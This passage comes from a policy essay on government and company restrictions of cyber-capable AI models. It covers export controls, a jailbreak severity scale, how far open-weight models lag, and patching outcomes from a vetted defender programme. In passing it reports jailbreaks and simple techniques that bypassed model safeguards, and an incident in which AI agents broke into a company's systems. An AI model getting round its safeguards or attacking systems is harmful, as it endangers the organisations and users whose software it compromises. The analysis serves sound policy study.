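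Security specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Within two days of the directive, more than 80 had signed an open letter, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift it. One executive told SC Media (*100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*) that defenders have to obey such limits while attackers do not. This argument is strong for the kind of bug-finding in the Amazon report, which attackers could do with other models, but weaker for Mythos, which wrote working Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests.

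Nationality was also a poor way to identify dangerous users. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the Amazon method, and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have helped to fix it.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

One problem was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which combines four measures.

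| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

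The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because no fix is expected, but they cannot lower it. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring at CJS-0, regardless of the other three factors.

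This is why a jailbreak that finds the Log4Shell flaw would have rated severe in December 2021 but would rate CJS-0 today. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would also score zero for capability gain, so under this scale it would not have justified emergency action.

The rule makes sense for judging one jailbreak at one moment, because an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that duplicates a free tool. Over time it has the same weakness as OpenAI's shifting comparisons for GPT-2. Each time a company releases a more capable model, jailbreaks of every other model count as less severe under the rule, even though attackers can do more than before. The result also depends on who tests the alternatives, and in June the tester was Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale.

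Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to help draft the scale, but none of them has publicly committed to using it to decide when to restrict a model. Anthropic invited other developers and governments to comment on it. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September sets no detailed technical standards.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send these letters privately and quickly. Kessler told Congress that other departments do not necessarily review them, as they do licence applications, and that they had not reviewed this one.

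The letter had two legal bases. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to an expert quoted by Dawn, the department had never used that section before. The other was a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' hacking abilities provide some factual basis for using the second rule, but finds no precedent for applying it to every foreigner in the world.

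Both depend on treating access to a model as an export. American law counts some disclosures inside the country as exports. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a French colleague, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. A Fable user, however, types questions and gets answers without ever seeing the weights or the source code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

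The government's best reply is that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this by comparing models with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can, with enough work, reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make a program controlled technology, distillation should not make a chatbot one. The comparison seems sound for a customer who asks Fable a few questions. It is less convincing for Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges with Claude, although a rule aimed at copying on that scale would not need to cover every foreign user.

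The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers a narrower theory, in which a model's particular answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. Blueprints for a missile part would be a clear case. But the letter covered the models as a whole and named no such items.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology, but the bill had not passed as of mid-November. The bill suggests that its supporters doubted BIS already had this power.

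### Export rules on weights and chips

Weights fit export law much better than access does, because they are files that someone can send abroad. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models as part of a wider rule on the spread of AI chips. The control did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can already download.

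Companies never had to follow the rule on exporting model weights. They had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS told its officers two days earlier not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not formally remove the category for weights until 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The government thus spent June blocking remote use of a model under general powers while declining to enforce its one specific rule against exporting a model's weights.

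The November rule that removed this category also restricts remote access, but to chips instead of models. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is low, at less than half the computing power that the 2025 rule would have let a company export without a licence as a small order. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority for all of this, since the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export.

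| Measure | What it restricts or requires | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 rule | Exporting the weights of some closed models | Never enforced, now withdrawn |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing compulsory (developers may offer early access) | In force |
| Directive of 12 June 2026 | Foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn, but BIS may reimpose it |
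| November 2026 rule | Chips for data centres that serve companies from embargoed countries | In force |

### Excluding countries and foreign-owned companies

Developers also exclude some foreign customers on their own initiative. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies based in countries it does not serve. Without that extension, a Chinese technology company could have bought access through a subsidiary in Singapore.

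Ownership is easier to check than nationality. A business customer can supply company records once, whereas the June directive would have required Anthropic to know every user's citizenship. The November rule on chips also depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters. But an ownership test treats all companies with a Chinese parent alike, so a hospital-software firm loses access along with a military supplier.

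These exclusions keep out only customers who are honest about who they are. The campaigns to copy Claude got around Anthropic's regional ban, though the ban raised the copiers' costs.

### Who should set the criteria?

In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel accepts that governments have a legitimate interest in powerful models. She objects to how the United States has pursued that interest, with a classified threshold, an undisclosed list of trusted partners and no recourse for those left out. She contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose Articles 91 and 92 let the AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them with help from independent experts. Developers can read those powers in advance and challenge a demand that exceeds them.

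Hurel also expects secrecy to damage relations with allies. Customers in Britain and Europe lost Fable overnight because of a dispute that didn't involve their governments. She thinks this will push countries to build their own models or adopt open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. She also points to new sovereignty plans in Britain and the EU, but projects of that size must have been in preparation before 12 June, so they are weak evidence of the directive's effect. If she is right that countries will turn to other models, the controls could move foreign users from a service that an American company monitors to models that nobody monitors.

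There is still a good case for letting governments decide. A developer earns money from releasing a model and cannot see the intelligence reports that might reveal who is trying to misuse the model. Developers are also hardly more open than governments about who gets access, since Anthropic declined to name most of the organisations it admitted to Project Glasswing. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

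Some secrecy is defensible too. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold. But it could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, what kind of evidence counts, how long a restriction lasts and how to appeal. The June directive included none of these. Kessler replied to critics in Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. Speed matters when a dangerous model is already on sale, but that is a better reason for an emergency order followed by a prompt review than for one with no review.

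### What has changed since July

The government finished the voluntary testing framework in August, as the executive order required. It had still not published the framework more than a month after the order's deadline, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke its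 public promises. It also criticises the accord for leaving companies unsure when the government may intervene and with what tools.

In July, a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward, given that the executive order is voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers had now seen that BIS could restrict a model if they ignored the voluntary process. Neither the order nor the accord prevents the department from sending another letter like the one of 12 June.

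## What does restriction cost, and how long does it work?

A restriction on a dangerous ability works only until someone else offers the same ability without it. Neither a cautious company nor the Commerce Department can stop a developer in another country from publishing the weights of a similar model. Restrictions therefore buy time, and a simple formula gives a first estimate of what that time is worth:

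*V* = (*h* − *b*) × *t*

Here *h* is the harm prevented each month, *b* is the benefit honest users lose each month, and *t* is the number of months until the same ability is freely available. Honest users lose this benefit when classifiers block harmless requests, when agents with fewer tools cannot finish tasks, and during interruptions such as the June directive.

Suppose, with invented figures, that withholding a model's ability to write exploits prevents $50 million of damage a month and costs honest users $20 million a month. Over twelve months, the restriction has a net benefit of $360 million. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after three months, the net benefit is only $90 million.

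The restriction is still worth having in both cases, but set-up costs can change that. If the developer spends $150 million on classifiers and vetting before the restriction starts, the twelve-month version has a net gain of $210 million and the three-month version has a net loss of $60 million. The restriction would have to last five months to break even. Set-up costs can be considerable. For example, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before its launch by moving staff from other teams.

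The formula also leaves out any benefit that lasts after the restriction ends. If defenders use the time to repair software, the flaws they fix stay fixed after attackers get a better model. A short delay could therefore be more useful than a long one if defenders fix more flaws during it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that scores about the same as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated company networks, where a model carries out a long attack by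 itself, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6, but its overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into an index, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the American government estimates the same model's lag at about four months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that another firm, Lyptus Research,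 compared the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete.

| Who measured it | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
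| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| US government | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

The invented example breaks even at five months, which is inside this range, so the choice of test could decide whether a restriction looks worthwhile.

Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the answers may get into its training data. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote.

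A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, which depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Moonshot's K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier open models had, but added that "the months are denser now". Lyptus found that the length of hacking task a leading model can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a model 5.7 months behind can handle tasks about half as long.

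The difference was largest in the skill that worried Anthropic most. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. But K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and it did not refuse any of this work.

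### How long did the restriction on Mythos last?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restriction delayed wide access to those capabilities by a little under five months, counting to the planned release of the weights.

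GLM-5.3 and Mythos seem close in their ability to build exploits. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench and the newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent, but on its own version of the test, so that score is not strictly comparable with Z.ai's.

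GLM-5.3 may be weaker at long attacks. Irregular, a security research firm, found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. The two estimates of GLM-5.3's lag also differ on this question. Counting back from August, a four-month lag would put it level with Mythos Preview, while a lag of six or seven months would put it level with the models before that.

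Z.ai limited the model's most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. But nobody can enforce such a limit once the weights are public, and Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards. Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, on tasks both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

The evidence on biology is much thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI also put GLM-5.2 a few months behind on biology tasks. CAISI's biology questions cannot give a second estimate because they measure how often and in how much detail a model answers, not whether the answers are right. A delay of a few months would also be less useful in biology, because nobody can update people's immune systems within weeks,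 as a browser maker can with its software.

### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

Some researchers think one of the abilities Anthropic restricted was already widely available. Soon after the Mythos announcement, AISLE, a company that sells a rival AI security system, took the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to small, cheap open-weight models. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the models recovered much of the same analysis. All eight recognised Anthropic's main example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

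Critics replied that AISLE had done the hardest part for the models by choosing the code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the models got hints and a description of the flaw to look for. In an online discussion of the results, one commenter counted 12 false alarms in 18 tests on harmless code. The sample is small, but that rate would cripple a real search. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions contained flaws, a model that wrongly flagged two-thirds of the others would raise about 6,660 false alarms.

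AISLE then built a simple scanner that searches whole codebases without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that it found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model. The scanner also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed, which is better evidence because AISLE already knew about the first flaw. Small models do not have to be as reliable as Mythos to be useful. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* points out that running a model ten times to find one flaw still makes sense if each run costs a tenth as much.

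However, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find flaws. AISLE's results do not contradict this. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, AISLE left open the possibility that Mythos was better at building usable exploits, though it expected the gap to close.

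Restriction therefore gained a different amount of time for each skill. For finding many kinds of flaw, *t* may have been close to zero, so restricting that skill protected little. Excluded defenders also lost little, provided they knew how to build a good scanner around a public model. For writing exploits, *t* was probably a few months.

Some attackers do not need a restricted model. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. Restricting Mythos could not have prevented that harm, so the harm does not belong in *h*.

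### Was the time used?

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners so that defenders could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available. It tracked progress in both the partners' own software and open-source projects.

The partners seem to have made good use of the time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release.

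Public records show a similar rise. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* counted serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Mythos may not have caused all of the measured rise, because public models were also improving and more people were using them to look for flaws.

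Progress was much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, reproduced the totals from Anthropic's public dashboard in May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked a later version of the dashboard for the security company VulnCheck.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | About five months after launch |
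|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws lists 202 as fixed, but its dashboard shows 421. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed therefore rose from 6 per cent to between 8 and 17 per cent.

In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of fixes partly to the software industry's convention of giving maintainers 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it expected many more fixes within that time. By the time of Garrity's count, the 90 days had run out or nearly run out for everything reported by 22 May, but even the higher figure equals only about a quarter of those 1,596 flaws. The totals omit some fixes because maintainers don't announce them.

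The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in May that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use, but that does not explain why its own totals are inconsistent. Garrity suspects that careless use of AI in keeping the records is partly responsible.

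Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90 per cent of the flaws it has checked are real, because the ledger has more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But those entries make up only 9 per cent of the ledger, about what would be expected if Anthropic were right. The larger problem is that Claude rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

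### Why finding flaws is faster than fixing them

AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than the work that follows. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces it, reassesses how serious it is, checks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report, unless maintainers ask for unchecked reports. By 22 May they had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious, and Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws. It had also reported 1,129 unchecked flaws of all severities at maintainers' request. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to understand each report and write a fix, and several asked Anthropic to slow down.

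According to Anthropic, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably excludes unpatched flaws, which made up 455 of the 530 serious ones reported by May. Delay also wastes work. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

Companies can patch their own code faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer maintainer. In three weeks, Claude Security customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. That figure includes flaws of every severity, so it isn't directly comparable to the 75 serious open-source flaws fixed by May. Still, it suggests that staff time limited repairs more than access to Mythos did.

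Publishing a security fix can help attackers until users install it. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update containing it reaches users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Slow updates become more dangerous once a model like this is freely available, so a restriction is most useful if software makers use the extra time to shorten the delay between writing a fix and delivering it.

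Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Z.ai's own ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. If those projects fix flaws as quickly as the ones Anthropic reported to, they could have fixed only a small fraction before Z.ai released the weights.

### Who bears the cost?

The people who lose most from a restriction are often not the ones it protects most directly. A large bank in Project Glasswing gets both the restricted model and safer software, while a small company outside the programme has to defend itself with weaker tools until the safer software reaches it.

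Hugging Face ran into this problem in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the company tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but switched to GLM-5.2 because their safeguards got in the way. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that the same openness could help stop millions of other attacks. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He told The Next Web that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The incident is a single case, but it shows that safeguards can hinder defenders during an attack, when they have no time to apply for vetted access.

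Academic biologists outside the vetted programmes face a similar but less urgent problem. Anthropic's figures on blocked requests measure how often the model refuses to help, but the number that belongs in *b* is how many experiments scientists delay or abandon as a result. That number could be much smaller than the number of blocked requests if the fallback model does nearly as well, or larger if researchers stop asking.

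Restrictions can also exclude whole countries, which may push them towards open-weight models. RUSI lists regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, and notes that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to African and Latin American customers. Restrictions on Mythos may strengthen this trend, but they cannot have started all of it, since Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

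### Do AI companies choose the winners in security?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, where companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies wanted it for their products, and those that got it could offer customers something their rivals could not. Selective access also lets AI companies earn money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

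Anthropic defended its limited release in May, saying that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone, and that limiting access at least gave the most important defenders a head start. It also offered qualifying customers' security teams the tools its partners had used with Mythos, to help them get more out of public models. OpenAI responded by promising objective criteria and admitting thousands of users.

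These are good reasons to limit access, but they do not settle who should choose the recipients. Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it sells its own scanning product, Claude Security, while deciding which other security companies may use its best model. Even a fair choice based on how many people depend on an organisation's software will favour companies that are already large.

It is harder to establish how much access matters commercially. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests a large advantage, but Mozilla compared different versions of Firefox and may have searched the later one more thoroughly. The best evidence against a large advantage is a three-month contest this summer to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai won using Z.ai's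 open-weight models. Tenzai's skill may have made up for a weaker model, so its win does not prove that access is unimportant. Smaller firms without that skill would probably be at a greater disadvantage, and customers they lose while waiting for an open model to catch up may not come back.
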